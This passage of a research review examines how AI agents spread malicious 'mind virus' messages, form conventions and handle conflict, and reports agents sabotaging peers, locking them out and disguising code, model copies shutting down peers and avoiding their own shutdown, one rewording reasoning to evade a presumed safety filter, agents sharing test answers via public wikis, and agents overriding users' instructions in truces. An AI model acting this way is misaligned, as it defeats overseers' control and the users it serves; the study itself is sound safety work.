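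In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on newer models. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. They had a language model write candidate messages, kept the ones that spread best and reworked them over several generations.

In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them tried to convert the others through private messages. A harmless message about the welfare of whales spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. A message calling for AI supremacy over humans did not spread among them, or among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. It did spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, some of which stopped their work and wrote code to spread it further.

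In the second setting, two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the researchers erased the conversation, so the message could remain only in the agents' files. Each newly compromised agent then met agents that had not seen the message. Agents that had copied it into the file containing their standing instructions compromised the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it.

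Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a short paragraph to the receiving agents' instructions that described mind viruses and told the agents to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped all four of the messages they tested, which asked for actions ranging from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting files. They also tried to evolve new messages to get past the warning, but none of more than 150 spread beyond one agent. Many of the warned agents "cured" the agent that had approached them by persuading it to rewrite its instructions.

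These cures seem to be strong evidence of mutual defence, but they were not entirely spontaneous. The warning asked agents to help stop the spread, and the researchers had put it in the agents' standing instructions, which carry more weight than a stranger's message. In this last respect, the warning resembles the defences that designers implant.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour is better evidence of spontaneous coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues put a harmful message into its standing instructions and connected the model to another agent. Without any paragraph about mind viruses, Sonnet refused to pass the message on, deleted it and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was about as easy to compromise in this setting as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether a group gets such warnings may therefore depend heavily on which models its agents run on.

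Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear case of a mind virus spreading from agent to agent on Moltbook. They searched posts up to 18 March 2026 and found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start one, from about 400 authors. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts kept asking agents to post on a particular board and to copy the invitation into their future posts. A few agents complied, but activity on the board died down soon after the seven accounts stopped.

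The conditions that slow the spread of malicious instructions probably slow warnings too. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents they were on a social network, the agents trusted messages less and the viruses spread less. In a simulated version of Moltbook, unrelated posts also diluted the viral message. A genuine warning from a stranger would face the same distrust and competition for attention.

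Anderson reads these experiments as evidence that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but adds that they may also show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really arise and spread among agents. Every successful message in the study contained an open request to pass it on, which is exactly what agents given the warning were told to look for.

### Bias that gives a warning nothing to describe

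Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied influence that involves no such request. Language models have accidental associations, for example between a particular three-digit number and lions. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number, had each agent in turn talk to the next, and then asked every agent to name its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal linked to the number, so a filter looking for that animal would have found nothing.

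In the main example, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest number made the first agent 1,386 times as likely to mention lions as it was without any conversation, and the sixth agent 9.4 times as likely. These figures exaggerate the effect, because talking about random numbers also made agents mention lions more often. Compared with random numbers, the strongest number made the first agent 65.6 times as likely to mention lions and the sixth 6.3 times as likely. The effect on the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of ten animals.

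The effect on truthfulness, which matters more than a favourite animal, was small. Weckbecker and colleagues used 684 questions about common misconceptions to test chains of three agents, comparing numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. The difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points, or about three questions, for the third.

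Even so, the experiment shows a limit of peer warnings, because an agent can't describe a threat it can't see. The agents in this chain would have seen only another agent's enthusiasm for a number. Rewording the messages breaks attacks that depend on exact phrasing, but it would not reliably remove this bias. Using a mixture of models might do more, because different models associate different numbers with a given animal.

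### How many agents need the warning

Epidemiologists use a simple condition to calculate how many people must be vaccinated to stop a disease, and the same condition also holds for warnings. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) applies this type of model to networks of agents, with the infection rate and the effectiveness of a "vaccine" as parameters.

Suppose that each compromised agent would compromise *R* others if nobody had received a warning. Warnings have reached a share *f* of the agents, and a warning blocks a share *e* of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Each compromised agent then compromises *R*(1 − *f*) agents without a warning and *Rf*(1 − *e*) agents with one. Together these come to

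$$R(1-f) + Rf(1-e) = R(1-fe)$$

The spread dies out if this number is below 1, which means that

$$f > \frac{1 - 1/R}{e}$$

With *R* = 4 and *e* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.75/0.8, so about 94% of agents must have received the warning. Warning half of them would slow the spread without stopping it. Each compromised agent would still compromise 2.4 others, and the fifth round would add about 80 agents instead of 1,024. With 95% of agents warned, just past the threshold, an outbreak that starts with one agent would still reach 25 on average before it ended.

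*R* depends on how many others each agent meets. At the 55% success rate that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, if each agent meets only one other, *R* is 0.55 and the message dies out by itself. If each agent meets ten, *R* is 5.5, and even a perfect warning would have to reach 82% of the population to stop it.

If the warning is too weak, it won't stop the spread even when every agent receives it. With *R* = 4, *e* must be above 0.75. For comparison, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents passed harmful goals to later agents through saved memories. A Claude Opus model that audited the memories cut the rate from 71% to 34%, which corresponds to an *e* of about 0.52. If a warning were only that effective, each compromised agent would still compromise nearly two others after every agent had received it.

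The condition also doesn't explain how the warning reaches so many agents. If agents pass it on themselves, each warned agent must on average warn more than one new agent, and the warning must spread faster than the harmful message. But the paragraph that protected agents so well in *Mind Viruses* tells them to refuse any request that they do something and pass the request on. Agents given that paragraph might therefore refuse to spread a warning that includes a request to forward it. A platform or an owner could avoid the problem by sending the warning to every agent directly, but this would no longer be spontaneous coordination.

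The model assumes that every warning is true. A false warning uses up attention, causes agents to refuse legitimate requests and may make them less willing to believe later warnings. Compromised agents can also produce false warnings. In the coding project, one agent that had adopted the AI supremacy message labelled another a "Hostile Artifact" and urged a third to help lock it out. The equation would count an agent that believed this accusation as protected.

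It also treats a warning as permanent, although agents forget. Suppose that each day a share *w* of the agents without the warning receives it and a share *l* of those with it loses it. Coverage then settles at *w*/(*w* + *l*). If *w* is 50% and *l* is 10%, coverage settles at 83%, below the 94% in the example. To stay above 94%, *w* must be more than 15 times *l*. Mira's promise left no lasting entry in its memory files, which suggests that losses could be high. Compromised agents may forget too, which would help the defence, but *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* reports goals that survived 100 unrelated sessions. Deleting the agents' memory did not fully stop the goals, because agents also passed them on through other files.

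Attackers who rewrite their messages make *e* fall over time. The paragraph about mind viruses held up because it described something every successful message had to contain, a request to pass it on, rather than particular wording. An attacker would have to find a message that spreads without that request. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a message with much subtler language about passing it on, but it reached even the next agent only about 5% of the time.

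Finally, an attacker may not need agents to spread anything. On Moltbook any post can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts may be easier than designing a message that copies itself. The seven accounts that promoted their board did this. *R* was well below 1 throughout, but the accounts could reach new agents for as long as they kept posting.

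## How groups of agents settle on a shared rule without being told to

To resist an attack together, agents need both a warning that something is wrong and a shared rule about what to do, such as "refuse file requests from strangers". Doug and Mira agreed on their rule by discussing it, but larger groups can settle on a rule that nobody proposed, because each agent adjusts to the others it meets. Researchers usually study this with trivial choices, such as between two letters, so that neither option is better and agents have no outside reason to agree on one.

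### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes the choices and scores from its last five interactions. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a larger population, so agents have a reason to match their partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

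Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one without being told to. With three of the four models, they agreed by about the fifteenth round. With Llama 2, the oldest model, they took longer. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly as those of 24.

Populations settled on some letters much more often than others. When the options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier play chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M.

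The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. After one successful match, an agent almost always played the same letter again, and after one failure it almost always switched to its partner's letter. But after two failures, agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This put slightly more Ms into the agents' memories, and successful matches then reinforced the lead. Testing a single agent before it had played anyone would not have revealed the bias.

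### Overturning a rule with a committed minority

Flint Ashery and colleagues next took populations that already agreed on one letter and added a committed minority, a few agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that would make everyone else switch.

| Model | Populations that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
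|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The models' thresholds ranged from zero to 67%, which is a majority. The threshold was zero for Llama 3.1 because its populations abandoned Q on their own. The Llama 3 figures are the least certain because they come from only three runs with a shorter memory.

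How reliably a rule forms is a poor guide to how well it lasts. Llama 3 populations settled on M every time, but six agents out of 48 could dislodge it. If the rule had been a cautious one, an owner watching the group follow it could not have known how fragile it was without adding some agents that broke it.

The percentages probably don't carry over to real defences. In the game, an agent that sticks to its letter loses points every time it meets a committed opponent, whereas an agent that refuses a suspicious request usually loses nothing when a peer grants it. But the threshold for a real rule would probably also depend heavily on the model and the rule.

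### Why a small trial can mislead

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the population grows. Running thousands of language models at once would have been too expensive, but an agent that remembers five interactions and chooses between two words can be in only 1,365 memory states. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate populations of any size.

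In tests of four models on eleven pairs of words, interaction between agents sometimes amplified their initial preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. Given "her" and "his", for example, groups of agents from two of the models usually converged on "her" and groups from the other two on "his", although individual agents from all four had nearly the same preferences. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

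Larger populations were more predictable. In a small population, a word can win because luck gave it an early lead, but luck averages out as the population grows. Above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 100% in the largest.

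An owner who tests a small group of agents may therefore see it adopt a cautious rule by luck, then deploy a thousand copies that always adopt a careless one. The reverse could also happen.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) removed even the reward for matching. Half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The software repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it what every other agent supports, and asks it to choose which option to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree.

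Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. It is 1 if everyone supports the first, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports the second. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m)+1]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the majority attracts each agent. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the larger side. The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities.

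Suppose β is 2 and 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. The next agent chooses that option with probability ½(tanh 0.4 + 1), or 69%, which is more than the option's current 60% share. If all 50 agents kept choosing this way, support would grow from 30 to about 35, then to 41 and 46, and would level off at about 49. If β were 1, the probability would be only 60%, the same as the option's current share, so the lead would not grow. A lasting majority forms only if β is above 1.

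Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of *N* agents has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. If that number is below about one, the group soon reaches a moment with no dissenters at all. This happens when

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. With β = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time and soon becomes unanimous. A group of 1,000 has about 20, and they will practically never all come round at once. It would need a β of about 3.5.

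For most models β also falls as the list of other agents gets longer, so consensus breaks down above a certain group size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold for consensus at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models date from 2024, and the limit rose with capability, so current models can probably agree in larger groups.

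Whether a few dissenters matter depends on the defence. If a rule only has to slow an attack, it may be enough for 980 out of 1,000 agents to follow it. If one careless agent can leak a password, the other 20 are a serious problem.

The limits also depend on what agents see. Groups of 200 had no trouble agreeing in the naming game, where each agent dealt with one partner at a time instead of reading a list of everyone's choices. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment also didn't include correct answers, unequal information or practical consequences. De Marzo told Öz that the agents meet one basic requirement for cooperation, but the study doesn't show them cooperating on anything complicated.

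### How agents that prefer a good rule can get stuck with a bad one

De Marzo also told Öz that individually aligned agents can settle into a bad collective state purely through conformity. An experiment with two meaningless letters can't show this, because neither letter is bad. The evidence comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, who used the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of options, most of them opposing political or social opinions. Models do have preferences about these, so the formula needs a second parameter, *h*:

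$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\}$$

A positive *h* means that the model favours the first option, and a negative *h* that it favours the second.

When groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 45 of the 50 agents started on "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. But when the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups ended up favouring renewable energy from every starting point.

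De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the view it would reach if its members started evenly split. This definition does not depend on which view is right. The agents only stated opinions, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a safety rule such as refusing strangers' requests.

If a safety rule followed the same formula, a group could settle on complying even though every agent in it prefers to refuse. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 in favour of refusing, each agent in an evenly split group refuses 69% of the time, and the group soon refuses almost unanimously. But if most of the group begins by complying, it settles at about 94% compliance and stays there.

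For β above 1, a group can get stuck in this way if the size of *h* is less than

$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2 the limit is 0.27, so to be sure of recovering, agents must prefer refusal strongly enough to choose it at least 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. At β = 4 they must choose it about 99% of the time. Stronger conformity therefore makes a bad rule much harder to escape, and De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models tend to conform more.

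The share of opinion pairs below the limit was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups on the disfavoured side, the formula predicted well which groups would stay there.

Stubborn agents, which never change their answer, can shift a group's view, and the shift can last after they leave. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 Gemma agents and reversed the group's view on gender, and the 50 kept the new view after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's view only while they were present. Since agents respond to what they see, a few agents that post constantly could have the same effect as a larger number.

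In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the theory implies that about 20 stubborn agents could push a group of 50 from refusing to complying. Only about three stubborn refusers could bring it back, because the other agents already prefer to refuse. So a cautious rule can be harder to displace than it was to form. When each agent leans strongly towards caution, the rule is much harder to displace and easier to restore. An owner could also include a few agents whose rule is fixed, although that defence would be designed rather than spontaneous.

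### Copying on a public wiki

In June 2026 thousands of agents developed shared conventions outside any experiment. OpenAI was testing them in sandboxes, environments meant to limit what an agent can reach. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions by looking up public statistics. The agents discovered that they could edit some small German wikis and used them to share questions and answers, so an agent still on its second question could prepare for its fourth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

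Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, and the wiki was not built for them. But their cooperation protected nobody and presumably spoiled a test of what each agent could do alone.

Four independent researchers and the wiki's operator later recovered the full record of edits. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to work out what each agent could have seen before it wrote. They focused on 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test questions. Most agents existed for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so anything passed from one group to the next had to go through the wiki.

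The agents mostly copied what they saw. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 entries in the list of recent edits, a newcomer had about a one in five chance of choosing it. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. Agents also copied wording. When most of the page used one form and most recent edits elsewhere used another, they followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore became internally consistent but different from the others. If a cautious rule spread this way, every agent on one page might follow it while agents on the next page didn't know about it.

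Copying forms in proportion to their use corresponds roughly to β = 1 in the earlier formula. A form that 60% of writers use will, on average, keep its 60%. Copying therefore doesn't tend to increase the share of the better form or even the more popular one, and which form wins depends on early moves and luck.

The agents' own habits sometimes overrode what they saw on the page. When a page contained only "confirmed" in lower case, 14% of newcomers still wrote "CONFIRMED". Habit had less effect on terms invented on the wiki. Some agents called the fourth round of a test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" just 5% of the time. By analogy, caution that a model has learned in training should survive some bad examples. A rule that agents make up on the spot, such as one against a particular sender, is more like "R4" and could disappear once the page shows something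 else.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer such a population without access to the models. That is plausible, but the record is observational and includes no experiment in which someone planted a convention. It also doesn't show which pages agents read. Agents on the same page often had the same task at the same time, which could account for some of the similarity. Their names are harder to explain this way, because popular name parts such as "Watcher" and "Scout" came and went from one day to the next.

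### A shared store that agents thought was private

The agents on the wiki could at least see that others had been there. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use one another's work when nothing told them that other agents existed. Their study was a response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents turned a shared software cache into a message board.

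Each trial had four agents and a store where they could save notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one trial, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up those of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had separate problems that they could solve alone.

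With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original code, got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store and exactly the same instructions, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions, so success depended on the shared store.

One ordinary sentence in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting", had almost as large an effect. Without it, the number of trials in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, again in both versions. Every agent looked in the store at the start, when it was still empty. The sentence made GPT-6 Astra agents look again after their partner had written something, and made them more likely to save their own result. Similarly, a peer warning in a shared store would work only if one agent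 wrote it down and the others looked afterwards.

Models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote anything to the store. In the original version, agents read each other's entries in all 50 trials with GPT-5.4, in 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini agents in the problem pairs never saved a result, so there was nothing useful to find. When the researchers put the missing number in the store beforehand, these agents found and used it every time. Across all models, there were 501 trials in which an agent listed the store and saw another agent's entry, and in 493 of them at least one agent went on to read such an entry.

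The agents probably weren't trying to communicate. GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results in all 50 trials whether the store was shared or private, which suggests that they were keeping notes for themselves. In the original version, 381 agents in the problem pairs read another agent's entry, but only 21 of them referred to another party in their recorded reasoning. The task also named the two halves of the problem, for example "C_A" and "C_B", so agents knew what to look for. Agents that have to invent a label for a warning would not have this help.

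The size of the effect varied more than its direction. When the second researcher wrote new instructions and tasks, GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell to 13 of 50, although those runs also used a lower reasoning setting. With GPT-5.4 mini, agents read each other's entries in 33 of 50 trials in one version and 6 of 29 in the other. GPT-5.4 mini sometimes put several actions in one reply when run with the second researcher's software, which discarded those replies.

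Entries in the store did not show who had written them. In one trial, an agent with a separate problem found another agent's answer, 77, saved under the label it had used for its own. It recognised that 77 was wrong because it had already calculated 52. The agents with half a problem could not check the number they needed in this way, so they would have had little reason to reject a false one, though Abrahamsson and colleagues did not plant any. They recommend giving agents separate stores unless sharing is intended, and recording who wrote each entry.

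## Conflict, trust and conformity in Anthropic's multi-agent experiments

The agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment lost nothing when another agent used their notes. In August 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's most advanced models, described experiments in which cooperating was harder. Some agents had conflicting instructions, so only one of them could carry out its own. Others had to decide whom to believe, or competed with copies of themselves for customers or computing time. All of them ran on Claude models, which include the mid-sized Sonnet line, the larger Opus line and the most capable line, Mythos.

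### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same Python server program and told each to move it to a different programming language. Each agent worked from its own machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own code.

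Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, and by passivity if all but one agent gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were unsettled.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Anthropic's explanation is that the older models didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do, and so kept escalating and used their instructions to justify it. In the successful runs, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They often left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

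The truce rate describes only how a run ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, and the run counted as a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. Sonnet 5, from the mid-sized line, had the second-highest truce rate. Mythos 5 would not suit an owner who wants agents that do not sabotage other agents' work, because its agents made peace only after a period of sabotage.

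An unplanned conflict between agents gives another reason for caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that, during work on maths problems, faulty software sometimes started several copies of the model in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limited allowance of requests to an outside service. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and took steps to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it.

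The report of this incident mentions no truce, although one should have been easier to reach than in the experiment because the agents' instructions didn't conflict. To reach a truce, agents have to realise that they have peers and work out what those peers want, and an agent that blames a filter doesn't see anyone to negotiate with.

Anthropic's monitoring covered most of the company's internal use of the model and found only this one case. Most of those agents presumably don't share a workspace, so the result is weak evidence of how agents behave when they do. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers created the experiment's conflict and gave the agents the administrative powers they used in it. The 98% therefore comes from one staged situation, repeated many times, and an owner can't use it to estimate how often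 such conflicts occur or how they usually end.

### What a truce is worth to the owners

A truce stops the sabotage, which is good for everyone who uses the program, but it doesn't settle which language the program should be written in. Agents dealt with that question in very different ways.

Some agents asked a human. In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents compared how well the program performed in each language and let the winner take over the code. In one run, the agent assigned to Rust thought Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposed contest "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against seeming to choose a measure because it favoured Rust. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, conceded politely and abandoned their users' instructions.

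The commentary argues that the truce succeeded but was a failure of delegation, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for in an agreement they had no part in. This is slightly unfair to the agents, since two users were bound to be disappointed if the program could be in only one language. But all three users, including the one whose language was chosen, lost the chance to make the decision themselves. The agents chose performance as the criterion, but a user might have wanted Go because the staff already knew it, or might have dropped the request on learning that a colleague had made a different one.

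Asking takes time, so it isn't always worth it. Let *q* be the probability that the agents choose something other than what the owners would have agreed on, *L* the cost of undoing that choice and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. Asking is better when

$$qL > D$$

If the agents' test has nothing to do with the owners' priorities, the three languages are equally likely to be the right one, so *q* is 2/3. If redoing the work would take 30 hours, asking is worth losing up to 20 hours to the delay. The agents could also have run their contest and sent the results to the owners, who could then have made the decision with better information.

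Anthropic counts both contests and appeals to a human as truces, and doesn't say how many of the 98% left the choice to people. An owner would need that number more than the total. An agent that can set aside its instructions to end a pointless fight can also set them aside for worse reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that the benefits of autonomy come at the expense of human oversight.

The commentary recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate. Agents would have only the administrative powers they need, the system would halt and call a human when agents kept overwriting one another, and someone other than the agents would judge whether the work was done. The halting rule would probably have ended most of these conflicts early. It would also have worked on the older models, which rarely stopped by themselves.

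Merely giving one agent a title seems to achieve little. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups formed their own teams, some received a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent whose assignments the others were to follow. All the games were bad, and the form of organisation made little difference. According to the commentary, the chief executive had little effect because it had no actual powers, such as the power to cancel another agent's work.

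The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had most of their changes accepted. A peaceful group may therefore just be one whose members avoid each other, and it would probably be slow to notice an attack on one of them.

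### One liar among four sources

Agents need to know whom to believe in order to defend one another. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four "scouts", each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the listener's decisions. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

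Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout as soon as its reports contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

This was a fairly easy test of suspicion. The scouts followed a script, so the liar never adapted, made excuses or built up trust to exploit later. It also worked alone. If two of the four scouts had told the same lie about a route that all four could see, each honest scout would have contradicted two others, just as each liar would, and the rule that exposes a single liar would have flagged all four or none. An attacker who can run several accounts can easily arrange this.

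### A fact that only one agent knows

In the opposite situation, one agent is right and the rest of the group is wrong. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a bad option, while facts known only to individual members show that another is better. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies in people, which found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones and were less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

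Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on choices of this kind between two job candidates, investments or properties. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time, so most models did worse after discussion than they would have by chance.

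The result also holds for other models. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 such tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. In one task, a group must choose where to evacuate people. All the agents know that a bridge leads to one town and a tunnel to another. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone seems minor, but together they rule out the bridge.

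The agents could reason well about these facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on a subset of 18 tasks. Most of the failure came from facts that nobody mentioned. Asking agents to share all their information helped much less than forcing them to. Larger groups also did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven.

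A short procedure recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summed up the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain. GPT-4.1 groups then got 80% of the 18 tasks right, although nobody had told them that their information differed.

This matters for peer warnings. An agent that has seen half of a suspicious pattern, such as one odd request for a file, is in the same position as the agent that knows about the dam. It may not mention the request, because it doesn't know that a peer received the same one. The summaries that Doug and Mira posted had the same effect as this procedure, though they weren't intended to. A warning about an obvious attack should be easier to pass on, since the agent giving it knows that it matters.

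### Why more suspicion mends one failure and worsens the other

The listener who believed the lying scout was too trusting, while a group that ignores its best-informed member is not trusting enough. Anthropic therefore argues that simply making agents more or less suspicious would replace one failure with the other.

To see why, suppose an agent cannot tell lies from valuable news, and rejects any report that goes against the consensus with probability *s*. If a share λ of such reports are lies, the agent makes a mistake with probability

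$$\lambda(1-s) + (1-\lambda)s$$

The first term covers the lies the agent accepts, and the second covers the truths it rejects. Among the scouts, a report that contradicts two others is always a lie, so λ is 1 and more suspicion always helps. In the hidden-facts task nobody lies, so λ is 0 and more suspicion always hurts. If half of all dissenting reports are lies, the agent is wrong half the time at every level of suspicion. It can improve only by rejecting lies more often than it rejects truths.

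Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at one skill without getting worse at the other. It still chose wrongly in about 15% of the hidden-facts episodes, and a single informed agent would have got nearly all of those right.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over a group. Their model has three main quantities. The first, *c*, is the probability that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The second, *a*, is the probability that an agent who does this also adopts the answer privately. The third, γ, measures how much more often agents who see dissent move towards the right answer than away from it. While the correct minority is small, each round of discussion multiplies it by

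$$\Lambda = 1 + (1-c)\gamma - ca$$

The minority grows if Λ is above 1, which requires that

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% a round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

The formula also distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. If agents become half as willing to be moved by anyone, γ and *a* both halve and the limit stays at 55%. At *c* = 40% the minority still grows, but by only 8% a round, so a short discussion may end too soon. If agents instead become suspicious only of dissenters, γ halves to 0.3 while *a* stays at 0.5, and the limit falls to 37.5%. The correct minority then shrinks at *c* = 40%, because the same suspicion of dissenters that catches a lone liar silences the agent that is right.

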